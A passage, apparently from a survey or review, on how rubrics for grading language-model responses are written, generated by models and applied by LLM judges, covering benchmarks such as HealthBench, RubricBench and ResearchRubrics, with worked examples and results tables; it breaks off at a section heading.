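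Qin and colleagues' criteria cover only what the instruction explicitly requests, not truthfulness or harmlessness, so a response could get full marks while giving dangerous advice.

### HealthBench: points for good and bad behaviour

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades responses in 5,000 health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses. Its rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

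A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good response does and negative points if it describes a failing. A physician could, for example, subtract points for telling someone with chest pain to wait until morning. Users rarely ask a model to avoid dangerous advice, so a list of their requests would miss this criterion.

Most criteria belong to one conversation, but 34 are shared across many. According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced on the website Wizwand, these 34 cover particularly important kinds of behaviour, which physicians validated by consensus. The shared criteria work much like FLASK's skill rubrics. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, also combines general criteria with ones specific to each question.

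A chart by OpenAI labels the consensus criteria as validated by two or more physicians, which suggests that the other criteria were not checked this way. In the chart, seven OpenAI models score between 82.6% and 92.8% on the consensus criteria, but between 32.0% and 59.8% on the whole benchmark. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from criteria that fewer physicians checked.

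### Turning a prompt into seven criteria

Suppose a user writes: "I'm cooking for six on Friday. One guest is vegetarian and another is allergic to nuts. Suggest a starter, a main course and a dessert that everyone can eat. I have two hours in total. Give me a shopping list too." A hasty first draft of the rubric might have the four criteria on the left.

| First draft | Problem | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
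| The menu suits the guests. | Vague | (1) Every dish is vegetarian (e.g. no fish, meat stock or gelatine). (2) A dish contains nuts (negative points). |
| The menu has three courses and takes no more than two hours. | Double-barrelled | (3) The menu has a starter, a main course and a dessert. (4) The stated times add up to no more than two hours. |
| There is a shopping list. The shopping list has enough food for six. | Overlapping | (5) A shopping list names every ingredient in the dishes. (6) The quantities, in the recipes or the list, are enough for six. |

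The author then adds a seventh criterion, which the user didn't ask for: the response tells the cook to check packaged ingredients for traces of nuts.

Two graders could easily disagree about what "suits the guests" means. Qin and colleagues describe the same problem with an InFoBench question on whether a hotel questionnaire is "helpful". The double-barrelled criterion has no correct verdict for a three-course menu that takes three hours, unless someone has told the grader that both parts must hold. With the overlapping pair of criteria, a response without a shopping list loses two points for one omission. After the repair, it loses one point if its recipes give suitable quantities.

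Benchmark designers have rules against these faults. The guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, pair bad criteria with good ones:

- **Atomic:** A criterion tests one fact or requirement. "Identifies the God of War as Ares" and the names of his parents should be separate criteria.
- **Self-contained:** The grader needs no other source. "Calculates the length of side AB" should include the answer, 12 metres.
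- **Specific:** "Uses a bullet-point list" is better than "clearly formatted".
- **Mutually exclusive:** No two criteria grade the same information.
- **Easy to verify:** The grader can check the criterion without much work.

*LexRubric* similarly requires that a grader can apply each criterion using only the response. *RubricBench* (2026) has annotators write criteria before they see any responses, so that the rubric can't favour one of them. Its annotators also include implicit requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

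Following these rules can make a rubric less valid. The user cares how long the cooking really takes, but the grader can check only the times stated in the response, so a model that understates them will pass. "Atomic" is also hard to define. The criterion about the three courses could become three criteria, which would triple the penalty for leaving out all three courses.

There is little agreement about how detailed a rubric should be. *RubricBench* has 2 to 10 criteria per task and *GIM* recommends 5 to 20, while *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, has 38 to 49.

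### What levels and checklists can express

Levels suit qualities that come in degrees. For example, rating a speech's persuasiveness on a scale is more natural than checking off facts. Levels also let the rubric's author make one failure decisive. If a menu meets every request except being nut-free, because the dessert has almonds, a level description can give it a 1, while a checklist with equal weights would give it six out of seven. A point system like HealthBench's can fix this by making the penalty for nuts larger than the total points for the other criteria.

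But a scale works only if responses fail in roughly the order its author expected. Suppose a 4 means "safe for everyone, with a minor slip" and a 3 means "safe for everyone, but takes too long". An otherwise excellent menu with no shopping list fits neither description well. Like any single score, a 3 also doesn't show what went wrong.

Checklists don't distinguish near misses from large ones. A menu that takes two hours and five minutes fails the time criterion just as one that takes five hours does. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a middle verdict, "partially satisfied", worth half the credit, but the grader then has to decide what counts as partial. The rubric's author could instead add a second criterion with a limit of three hours. The two criteria would deliberately overlap, so a five-hour menu would fail both.

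Some qualities, such as whether the three courses go well together, are hard to express as yes-or-no criteria. In *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents on everyday problems, experts label each criterion objective or subjective and confine unavoidable matters of taste to optional criteria. This makes the verdicts easier to defend, but taste then counts for less in the score, even if users care about it a lot.

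### Writing and reviewing rubrics for professional work

Automated tests can show that code still works but not whether it is tidy or easy to maintain. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) therefore combines tests with rubrics for 284 tasks in which coding agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or restructure code without changing what it does. The rubrics average 10.5 yes-or-no criteria for questions and about 17 for the other two kinds of task.

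Experienced software engineers write each task, its rubric and a reference solution that passes every check. The reference solution guards against criteria that are impossible to meet or contradict each other. A separate quality-control team reviews the task, and then three more experts audit it independently. The team drops a criterion if at least two of the three call it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

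An over-prescriptive criterion demands one method when others would work. A likely example is in BiGGen Bench, where one prompt asks for the product of three positive integers whose squares add up to 560, and the grader checks whether the response repeatedly substitutes the variables to reduce 560. A model that instead tried the squares below 560 and found 20² + 12² + 4² would reach the correct answer of 960 but lose marks under this criterion.

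In *SWE Atlas*, an agent fails a task if it misses a single mandatory criterion, so one bad criterion can fail an otherwise correct solution. The audit also keeps a criterion when only one of the three experts objects to it.

Reviewers of other benchmarks have found many criteria to fix. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts from eight professional fields made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. They also looked for valid solutions that a rubric would wrongly reject. The team changed some tasks and rubrics after the review but did not have people check them again. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model first flags criteria that look ambiguous or seem to test two things at once. An expert then decides whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete each one, and a rubric usually needs two or three rounds.

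Teams disagree about whether models should help draft rubrics. For *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude or Gemini drafts a rubric from the prompt and an expert's reference answer. Experts then develop the draft into detailed criteria, at least one other expert reviews them, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. Sharma and colleagues kept models out of the writing because they worried that reviewers would anchor on a model's draft. Neither procedure shows which approach produces better rubrics, because that would require comparing rubrics of both kinds for the same tasks.

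ResearchRubrics covers 101 prompts for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. It has 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per prompt, with weights from −5 to 5. One person writes the prompt and rubric, a second suggests changes until satisfied, and a third makes a final review. Sharma and colleagues call all three "experts", meaning people with a strong science or engineering background who are good at designing tasks. The writers chose topics they were familiar with but, unlike HealthBench's physicians, were not necessarily specialists in them.

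### Do the rules for writing criteria work?

The evidence for these rules is thin. In *SWE Atlas*, three LLM judges graded the same responses, and Cohen's kappa for each pair was between 0.74 and 0.84. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this agreement to their atomic, self-contained criteria, but they report no comparison with criteria that break the rules. They also instruct the judge to answer "no" if any part of a criterion with several checks fails, so some of the criteria may not be atomic. Qin and colleagues compared yes-or-no questions with an overall score, but the two methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one rule.

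Sharma and colleagues tested the use of concrete examples more directly. Many of their criteria include short lists of examples, such as relevant studies or policies. In one test, a language model deleted only these lists. In another, a model rewrote each criterion as one sentence of about 100 words, adding facts, definitions and examples. The researchers then used macro F1 to measure how closely an LLM judge's verdicts matched human verdicts. The table shows the results for "met" or "not met" verdicts on reports from three research agents.

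| Agent | Examples deleted | Original criteria | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The examples raised macro F1 by 0.012 to 0.028 when the judge had two verdicts to choose from, and by 0.025 to 0.036 when it could also choose "partially satisfied". In their text, Sharma and colleagues report gains of 3–4% for two verdicts and 2–3% for three, which doesn't match their table.

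Even these small gains don't show that examples make a criterion better. The paper describes only one set of human verdicts, presumably based on the original criteria, which included the examples. If so, the judge without examples had less information than the people it had to match. The results support giving people and LLM judges the same examples. To test whether examples improve the criteria, the researchers would also need people to grade without them.

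The rewriting experiment is closer to a test of atomicity, because a 100-word sentence can contain many requirements. Macro F1 fell by about 0.2, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to changes in meaning and emphasis. This is plausible, since they had told the model to add any missing information. The judge may have applied the longer criteria correctly and still disagreed with people who had graded against the shorter ones. A cleaner test of atomicity would join two existing criteria without changing their content and have both people and LLM judges grade with each version.

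### What expert rubrics cost

Reported hours are hard to compare because they cover different work. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt and just over one per criterion, but that total covers the whole benchmark, not only writing the criteria. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) took about 1,200 person-hours for 20 financial "scenes", each with six tasks that share a rubric. Its average of about 60 hours per scene includes preparing case files, removing personal details and writing reference answers.

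*LexRubric* reports that each legal expert received between $44.10 and $73.50 per task, depending on difficulty, for work on the reference answer and the rubric. Three experts worked on each task in turn, so the total was about $132 to $221 per task, or roughly $7 to $12 per criterion for an average rubric of 19 criteria.

Grading is a separate cost that recurs with every new model, whereas the rubrics are written only once. Qin and colleagues put the cost of having three experts grade 250 responses at $1,416 for 24 hours of work, while GPT-4 graded the same responses for $19.40. An LLM judge can therefore remove most of the grading cost, but not the cost of writing the rubrics.

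Well-funded teams can afford expert-written rubrics, so *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, overstates the cost for them by calling it "prohibitive". HealthBench has nearly 50,000 criteria, and *PRBench* (2025) has more than 19,000 for over 1,100 tasks in finance and law. But the cost is a real obstacle for a small team, or for anyone who needs a rubric for each of a million prompts.

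Experts can write rubrics faster by reusing criteria. *FinProBench* first writes a rubric for a professional role, then adapts it to each task, keeping 60–70% of the criteria and writing the rest for the task itself. This cut the time per task from about four hours to 35 minutes.

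## Rubrics that language models write for a single task

Expert rubrics are expensive, so many researchers have language models write rubrics instead. Some of the main methods give the model only the prompt, others add expert rubrics for similar prompts, and others add sample responses.

### Checklists from the prompt alone

In TICK (Cook et al., 2024), a model reads the prompt and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, like the one for the landlord email. A judge then answers each question about the response. RocketEval (Wei et al., 2025) also has a judge work through a checklist, but the judge can be a small, cheap model.

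A model can also write criteria with positive and negative points, as HealthBench's physicians did. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, do this for HealthBench conversations. In one, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians wrote 14 criteria, including penalties for suggesting manoeuvres she couldn't perform on herself or herbal steam for a fever. Qwen wrote ten sensible but general criteria, such as recommending immediate transfer and listing warning signs.

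Five of Qwen's ten criteria also have the wrong sign. They describe good behaviour but carry negative points, such as −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The judge adds a criterion's points whenever a response meets it, so a response that meets all ten gains 17 points and loses 17, for a total of zero. This mistake may be common, since physician-written responses across 300 conversations averaged −0.035 under Qwen's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

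### Retrieving expert rubrics for similar tasks

Dhole and Agichtein's method, RubricRAG, requires a collection of prompts that already have expert rubrics. It finds the prompts most similar to a new one by comparing their embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A language model then receives these prompts and their rubrics as examples (20 for a HealthBench conversation) and writes criteria with points for the new prompt.

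For the woman in labour, this produced 12 criteria, and only one of the five negative ones had the wrong sign. The criteria were more specific, covering for example how to position the mother for transport, but they also overlapped. Two awarded 10 points each for urging transfer to a better-equipped facility, and a third subtracted 10 for failing to urge it, so omitting this advice lowered a response's score by 30 points relative to including it.

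*From Cases to Criteria* (2026) describes a more elaborate form of retrieval, in which a graph links past prompts and their criteria through shared concepts. It reports better agreement with expert rubrics than earlier automatic methods achieved.

### Measuring a generated rubric against an expert one

Dhole and Agichtein compute how similar each generated criterion is to each expert criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then choose a threshold τ and calculate three rates:

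- **Missed:** the share of expert criteria whose best match among the generated criteria is below τ.
- **Hallucinated:** the share of generated criteria whose best match among the expert criteria is below τ.
- **Redundant:** the share of pairs of generated criteria whose similarity to each other is above τ.

Suppose a model writes four criteria for the landlord email, and their similarities to the five criteria on the original checklist are as follows.

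| Generated criterion | Tap leaks | Asks for repair | 3 March | Under 100 words | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a repair | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Is polite | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Is courteous throughout | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Has a subject line | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With τ at 0.5, the model's rubric lacks three of the five expert criteria (the leak, the date and the word limit), so the missed rate is 3/5, or 0.60. Of the model's four criteria, only the subject line has no expert match, so the hallucinated rate is 1/4, or 0.25. The four criteria form six pairs. If "polite" and "courteous" are the only similar pair, redundancy is 1/6, or about 0.17. Lowering τ to 0.3 makes the leak count as a match and reduces the missed rate to 0.40 for the same rubric.

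The name "hallucinated" is misleading, because it is reasonable to want a subject line in an email. The expert may have left that criterion out only because the list was long enough.

With the threshold τ at 0.2, Qwen3-14B missed 56.4% of expert criteria when it saw only the prompt and 41.2% with retrieval. Retrieval also lowered the hallucinated rate from 55.7% to 41.6% but raised redundancy from 12.6% to 17.0%. These rates depend heavily on the threshold. With τ at 0.1, the hallucinated rate was 8.7% with the prompt alone and 3.1% with retrieval.

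These rates are probably based on word overlap. On ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, the average match for prompting alone was about 0.19, so over half of the criteria could plausibly have fallen below 0.2. When a language model judged similarity of meaning instead, the average was 0.52. Some of the "missed" criteria may therefore be present but worded differently.

A more useful test is whether the two kinds of rubric give the same response similar scores. Dhole and Agichtein scored the physician-written responses with both and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores.

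| What Qwen3-14B saw | Similarity in meaning | Correlation with expert-rubric scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Prompt and random examples | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Prompt and similar examples | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Prompt and similar examples, no reasoning before the answer | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |

Retrieval was the best method, but relevant examples account for only part of its advantage. Showing the model randomly chosen expert rubrics raised the correlation by 0.040, and replacing them with relevant ones added another 0.029. The random examples probably taught the model how to use negative points, since the average score jumped to near the physicians' 0.366. The largest step, 0.050, came from turning off the model's reasoning. Dhole and Agichtein don't report results for random examples without reasoning, so the effect of relevant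 examples is hard to separate from the effect of turning off reasoning.

A rubric can be worded more like an expert's without producing scores closer to the expert's. When Qwen was fine-tuned on expert rubrics, its rubrics shared more words with the experts' than when it was given random examples, but its scores correlated slightly less with the experts' scores (0.457).

### Contrasting a better response with a worse one

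Many datasets record which of two responses people or models preferred. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and asks for criteria that explain the preference. The model writes "hard rules", which the prompt states explicitly, and "principles", which cover unstated qualities.

One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both answers satisfy the hard rule that the response must be in the negative form, but only the preferred one satisfies the principle that the response should keep the sentence's original intent and structure. A model given only the prompt might not have written that principle.

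The same model then compares the two responses using the new rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the model picks the rejected response. This leaves rubrics for about 35,700 prompts, which they use to train one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge responses using the rubrics.

The filter is weak because a judge that chose at random would still let half of the useless rubrics through. It also cannot detect a criterion that makes a bad preference look justified. If annotators preferred a response because it was longer, a criterion rewarding "thorough explanation" would pass.

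Liu and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses with them. The pair averaged 70.1 across several judging benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for Qwen3-8B when it was prompted to do both. Liu and colleagues credit the quality of their rubrics, but they also trained the judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rubrics improved.

### Drafting from sample responses and sharpening the criteria

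Rubrics drafted by a model often contain criteria that every competent response meets. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each draft a rubric from the prompt, a reference response and a set of written principles. A model then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model uses two high-scoring responses to add criteria for what makes them exceptional. For instance, it might build on "Is the code correct?" with a criterion about handling an edge case within a certain running time.

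The output is a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Rubrics for writing and medical prompts average more than 30 criteria. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scores only about 0.6 on average, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the rubrics can distinguish between strong models.

A low average could also mean that the rubrics require things users don't need, such as a faster program when any correct one would do. The choice of exemplary responses is also somewhat circular, because Li and colleagues pick the responses that score highest under the draft criteria, so a quality missing from those criteria doesn't affect the choice. Their main evidence is that models improve when trained with the rubrics as rewards, which tests the criteria only indirectly.

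Sharma and colleagues found that macro F1 dropped when a model expanded human-written criteria, which is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues add criteria rather than rewriting existing ones, but the added details could also change what the rubric measures.

### Growing a tree of criteria

A model asked to write all of a rubric's criteria at once may write six about style and none about safety. The ARTS-Hybrid method in *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the rubric as a tree. It needs the prompt and six sample responses, ranging from weak to strong.

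The tree starts with a single node for overall quality. At each step, the program picks the most important unfinished node, giving less weight to deeper nodes. If a grader could check the node's criterion as it stands, the node becomes a leaf. Otherwise, a model proposes several ways to split it. For the dinner menu, "suits the guests" might split into "every dish is vegetarian" and "no dish contains nuts".

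A check of the wording first removes proposed splits whose criteria are unclear, irrelevant or overlapping, or fail to cover the parent node. Two judge models then score the six sample responses on the criteria in each remaining split. The program keeps the split whose criteria best separate the responses, produce similar scores from both judges, and don't duplicate each other's pattern of scores. When the tree is complete, a final check fills any gaps, a model gives each leaf a weight, and the program outputs the weighted leaves as a list.

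Both tests are useful, since 17.8% of the revisions that Qian and colleagues chose only by their results on the sample responses would have failed the wording check. However, the tests had little effect on accuracy, which remained no better than guessing. On 750 pairs of responses from RubricBench, judges picked the better response 48.1% of the time with criteria written directly and 49.9% with criteria revised using both tests.

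The evidence for the tree itself is also modest. With DeepSeek V4 Flash judging which criteria matched, tree-building covered 57.4% of expert criteria, compared with 52.2% for a single flat list. Qian and colleagues also generated one flat list for each model call the tree used, and these lists covered 56.8% on average. But the tree accumulates criteria from all its calls, so merging the flat lists would be a fairer comparison and might remove the tree's advantage.

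### Do generated rubrics grade as well as human ones?

RubricBench tests this with 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human preference label and a human-written rubric. It reports how often each of seven judges chose the human-preferred response with no rubric, with the judge's own rubric, and with the human-written rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
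| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Neither sampling more rubrics from the model nor having it revise them closed the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own complete rubric.

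This is strong evidence that the choice of criteria matters, but the gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why two judges did worse than chance without a rubric. More capable models have also come out since the benchmark was released in March 2026.

The generated rubrics fail partly because they don't account for flaws in the prompt. One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate, but the generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3% over one that asks. The gap between human and generated rubrics is largest on safety prompts, where the right response may be to refuse. With one rubric-writing method, Gemini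 3 Flash was right on 25.3% of these prompts using its own rubrics and 91.3% using human ones.

*RubricBench* also compares the generated criteria with the human ones, using the same idea of missed and unmatched criteria as RubricRAG.

| Method | Criteria per prompt | Human criteria covered | Generated criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
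| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The last column makes the longer rubrics look worse than they are. Most of the human rubrics have four to six criteria, so a rubric with 15 distinct criteria would leave at least 60% unmatched even if it covered every human criterion. Unmatched criteria also aren't necessarily irrelevant. In a separate sample, 17.9% of model-written criteria received the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10.1% of human ones. The low coverage is more serious, because a judge cannot apply a missing criterion.

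A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, the judge was right on 63.1% of JudgeBench pairs without a rubric and 58.6% with one that a model wrote from the prompt alone. On Chat-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, rubrics written the same way raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.5%.

Other researchers compare how generated and expert rubrics rank several responses, because the two kinds of rubric may have different score ranges. *GenRubric* (2026) does this for 700 prompts with responses from eight models, and *Rubricon* (2026) does it on four benchmarks.

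### Using one model's rubric with another model

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked whether different models interpret a generated rubric in the same way. In their framework, GER-Eval, a model writes five to eight criteria for a whole dataset, so the results apply only indirectly to rubrics for single prompts.

Several models scored the same texts with a rubric that Llama 3.3 had written. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 to 0.81 on chatbot dialogues, depending on the criterion, but only −0.04 to 0.16 on summaries of biomedical papers. With GPT-4o's rubrics, agreement was also higher on the dialogues than on the summaries, though it varied more on the dialogues (0.39 to 0.78).

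*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* concludes from this work that generating a rubric once and using it with every model is unsound, but the dialogue results don't support such a general conclusion. The biomedical results may reflect the judges more than the rubrics, because the models also did badly there with human rubrics. With those rubrics, their scores had Spearman correlations of only −0.09 to 0.30 with human scores on the biomedical summaries, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on the dialogues.

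### Can a model write criteria for what it doesn't know?

The main objection to generated rubrics is that a model cannot write criteria for what it doesn't know. If it doesn't know that a treatment is dangerous, it won't avoid recommending the treatment or write a criterion against it. When the same model writes the response, the rubric and the verdict, all three can contain the same error. The fall in accuracy on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, is consistent with this objection.

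But missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the failures. Recognizing that a savings calculation requires an interest rate takes no specialist knowledge, and Gemini 3 Pro can surely do it. The model may simply fail to include the rate as a criterion.

The usual reply is that reference answers, source documents or retrieved rubrics can supply the missing knowledge, but how well this works depends on where that material comes from. A reference answer from the same model adds little that the model didn't know. Expert rubrics do add knowledge, but someone has to write them first, and they help only with similar tasks. RubricRAG's test on HealthBench was unusually favourable because the retrieved rubrics came from the same benchmark as the test prompts and may have included some of the same criteria as those prompts' own rubrics.

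Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the instructions and source documents for four legal and business review tasks, whose expert rubrics have 58 to 73 criteria each. The model searched the documents in several ways, for example clause by clause through contracts, and produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. Together, these candidates covered 87.6% of the expert criteria.

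Grading with 400 criteria is impractical, so the researchers ranked the candidates without using the expert rubric and kept the top 60. Coverage of the expert criteria fell from 87.6% to 34.9%, although a different selection of 60 could have kept it at 87.6%. The drop is partly due to the ranking method, which ranks candidates higher when they closely resemble others in the pool and so tends to select near-duplicates. A single request to the same model had covered about 78% of the expert criteria, though its list may have had more than 60 items.

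Four tasks are a small sample, and the model that wrote the criteria also decided which ones matched, with no human check. Still, the results suggest that a model with the right documents can find most of what experts look for, and that choosing among its criteria is harder. On another task, which Karkehabadi and colleagues had used to develop the method, only 20% of the remaining misses required outside knowledge, while 40% lacked a specific name or figure.

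## How a grader decides whether a criterion is met

One criterion in the landlord checklist is that the email gives 3 March as the date of the first report. In Autorubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, an LLM judge grades this criterion and the other four in separate calls. Each prompt contains the email, one criterion and a label marking that criterion as a merit or a failing.

The judge decides only whether the response contains what the criterion describes. Under the default prompt, the judge should ignore the response's overall quality, be strict about facts but flexible about wording, and accept implied content. An email that mentions "my message of the third of March" should therefore pass. If a criterion describes a mistake, such as "A dish contains nuts", "met" means that the response makes that mistake, so a menu that mentions almonds only to warn against them doesn't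 meet the criterion.

The prompt can also include responses that people have already graded. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this against 819 human verdicts on university students' chemistry answers. With five graded examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched 80.7% of the verdicts, up from 78.0% without examples. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers reached 86.8%.

### Reasons and evidence

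Autorubric's judge gives its verdict first, then explains it in one or two sentences that quote the response. Language models generate text in order, so the explanation can't affect the verdict, although a model that reasons before answering may already have assessed the evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations.

Asking a grader for its reasons before its verdict makes the verdict more accurate, at least for models that don't otherwise reason before they answer. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, measured this with balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on "met" cases and its accuracy on "not met" cases. A grader that marks everything "met" therefore scores 50%. Writing a rationale before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's score from 75.5% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.0% to 77.4%.

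*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method that also requires evidence a program can check. A language model first turns a human rubric into a checklist with rules for what counts as evidence. The checklist stays the same for every response, so the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites passages from the response. A program then checks the citations against the rules. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored responses converts the marks to the human scale.

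With GPT-4o-mini grading argumentative essays, RULERS had a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores, compared with 0.46 when the judge gave one overall score. Applying RULERS' conversion to the human scale to the overall scores raised their kappa to 0.54, so part of the gain comes from the conversion. The remaining gap may overstate the checklist's advantage, because the statistical model learned from several scores per essay under RULERS and only one under overall scoring. On summaries, RULERS reached 0.40 and the converted overall scores 0.37, with standard errors of about 0.03, so there was no clear difference.

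The cited evidence itself added little accuracy. When Hong and colleagues removed it, kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on their four datasets, which is within the margin of error. Citations are more useful to a person who wants to check a verdict quickly. But finding the quoted sentence in an essay doesn't prove that it supports the verdict, and when a criterion fails because the essay omits something, such as a date, the grader has no sentence to quote.

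### Levels and abstentions

The more levels a criterion has, the more ways a judge can score it wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, which a language model had also labeled. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but only 38–58% of the time on four criteria with four levels each. On those four, its score was within one level of the label 85–93% of the time, and it tended to pick the ends of the scale. The dataset has only one yes-or-no criterion, and a judge is more likely to match the label by chance with two options than with four, so this result doesn't show that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable in general.

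Autorubric also lets the judge answer "cannot assess", for example when an attachment is missing. Suppose the landlord checklist had a sixth criterion requiring an attached photo of the leak, and the judge can't open the photo. By default, Autorubric leaves the criterion out, so the email still scores 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Counting it as not met would give 3 out of 6, or 0.50, and half credit would give 0.58. The prompt tells the judge to abstain rarely. Under the default rule, a judge that abstained whenever a criterion was hard to assess would grade responses mostly on the easy ones.

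### When criteria share a call

Separate calls send the same response to the judge again and again, so some evaluators put the whole rubric into one call. The verdict on a criterion can then depend on which other criteria are in the call, even though the response hasn't changed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference" and tests for it in four ways:

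- **Expansion:** comparing the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in the full rubric.
- **Subsetting:** comparing a smaller set of criteria with a larger one that contains it.
- **Reordering:** shuffling the criteria.
- **Noise:** adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

The table shows the results of the expansion test for two open models. ResearchQA is a benchmark of scholarly questions with criteria written for each question.

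| Benchmark | Scale | Judge | Verdicts unchanged | Responses with every verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Met or not met | Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% |
| HealthBench | Met or not met | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% |
| ResearchQA | 0 to 4 | Qwen3-32B | 72.0% | 25% |
| ResearchQA | 0 to 4 | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 12% |
| FLASK | 1 to 5 | Qwen3-32B | 70.1% | 41% |
| FLASK | 1 to 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 24% |

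Randomness can't explain these changes, because at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers repeated a call with a different random seed. The last column makes the problem look worse than it is for any single verdict, because if each of ten verdicts independently had an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would do so only 30% of the time. The HealthBench test set has only 50 conversations, so 36% means 18 of them.

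The effects of interference can cancel out in the total score. In one FLASK task, Qwen3-14B graded an answer that filled in a blank with "business ethics management". It gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when it judged each skill alone, and 4, 2 and 4 when it judged all three together. The total was 10 both times, but an evaluator interested in factuality would get a different result.

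The proposed remedy, SARA, trains the judge to grade criteria together as it would grade them alone. The judge analyzes all the criteria in one call. A slowly updated copy of the same model then processes each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt, and training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's. This requires no labeled data. On ResearchQA, the share of answers on which Qwen3-8B kept every verdict rose from 22% to 59%, but on HealthBench, Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%. The method requires access to a model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

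A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Before SARA training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench verdicts when it judged criteria together and on 72.9% when it judged them separately. SARA treats the separate verdicts as the standard, and after training, agreement on criteria judged together fell to 73.1%. For the 14B and 32B Qwen models, separate verdicts were slightly closer to GPT-4.1's than joint ones. But GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so a better test would compare both methods with human verdicts, as Huynh and colleagues do.

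### How often single verdicts are right

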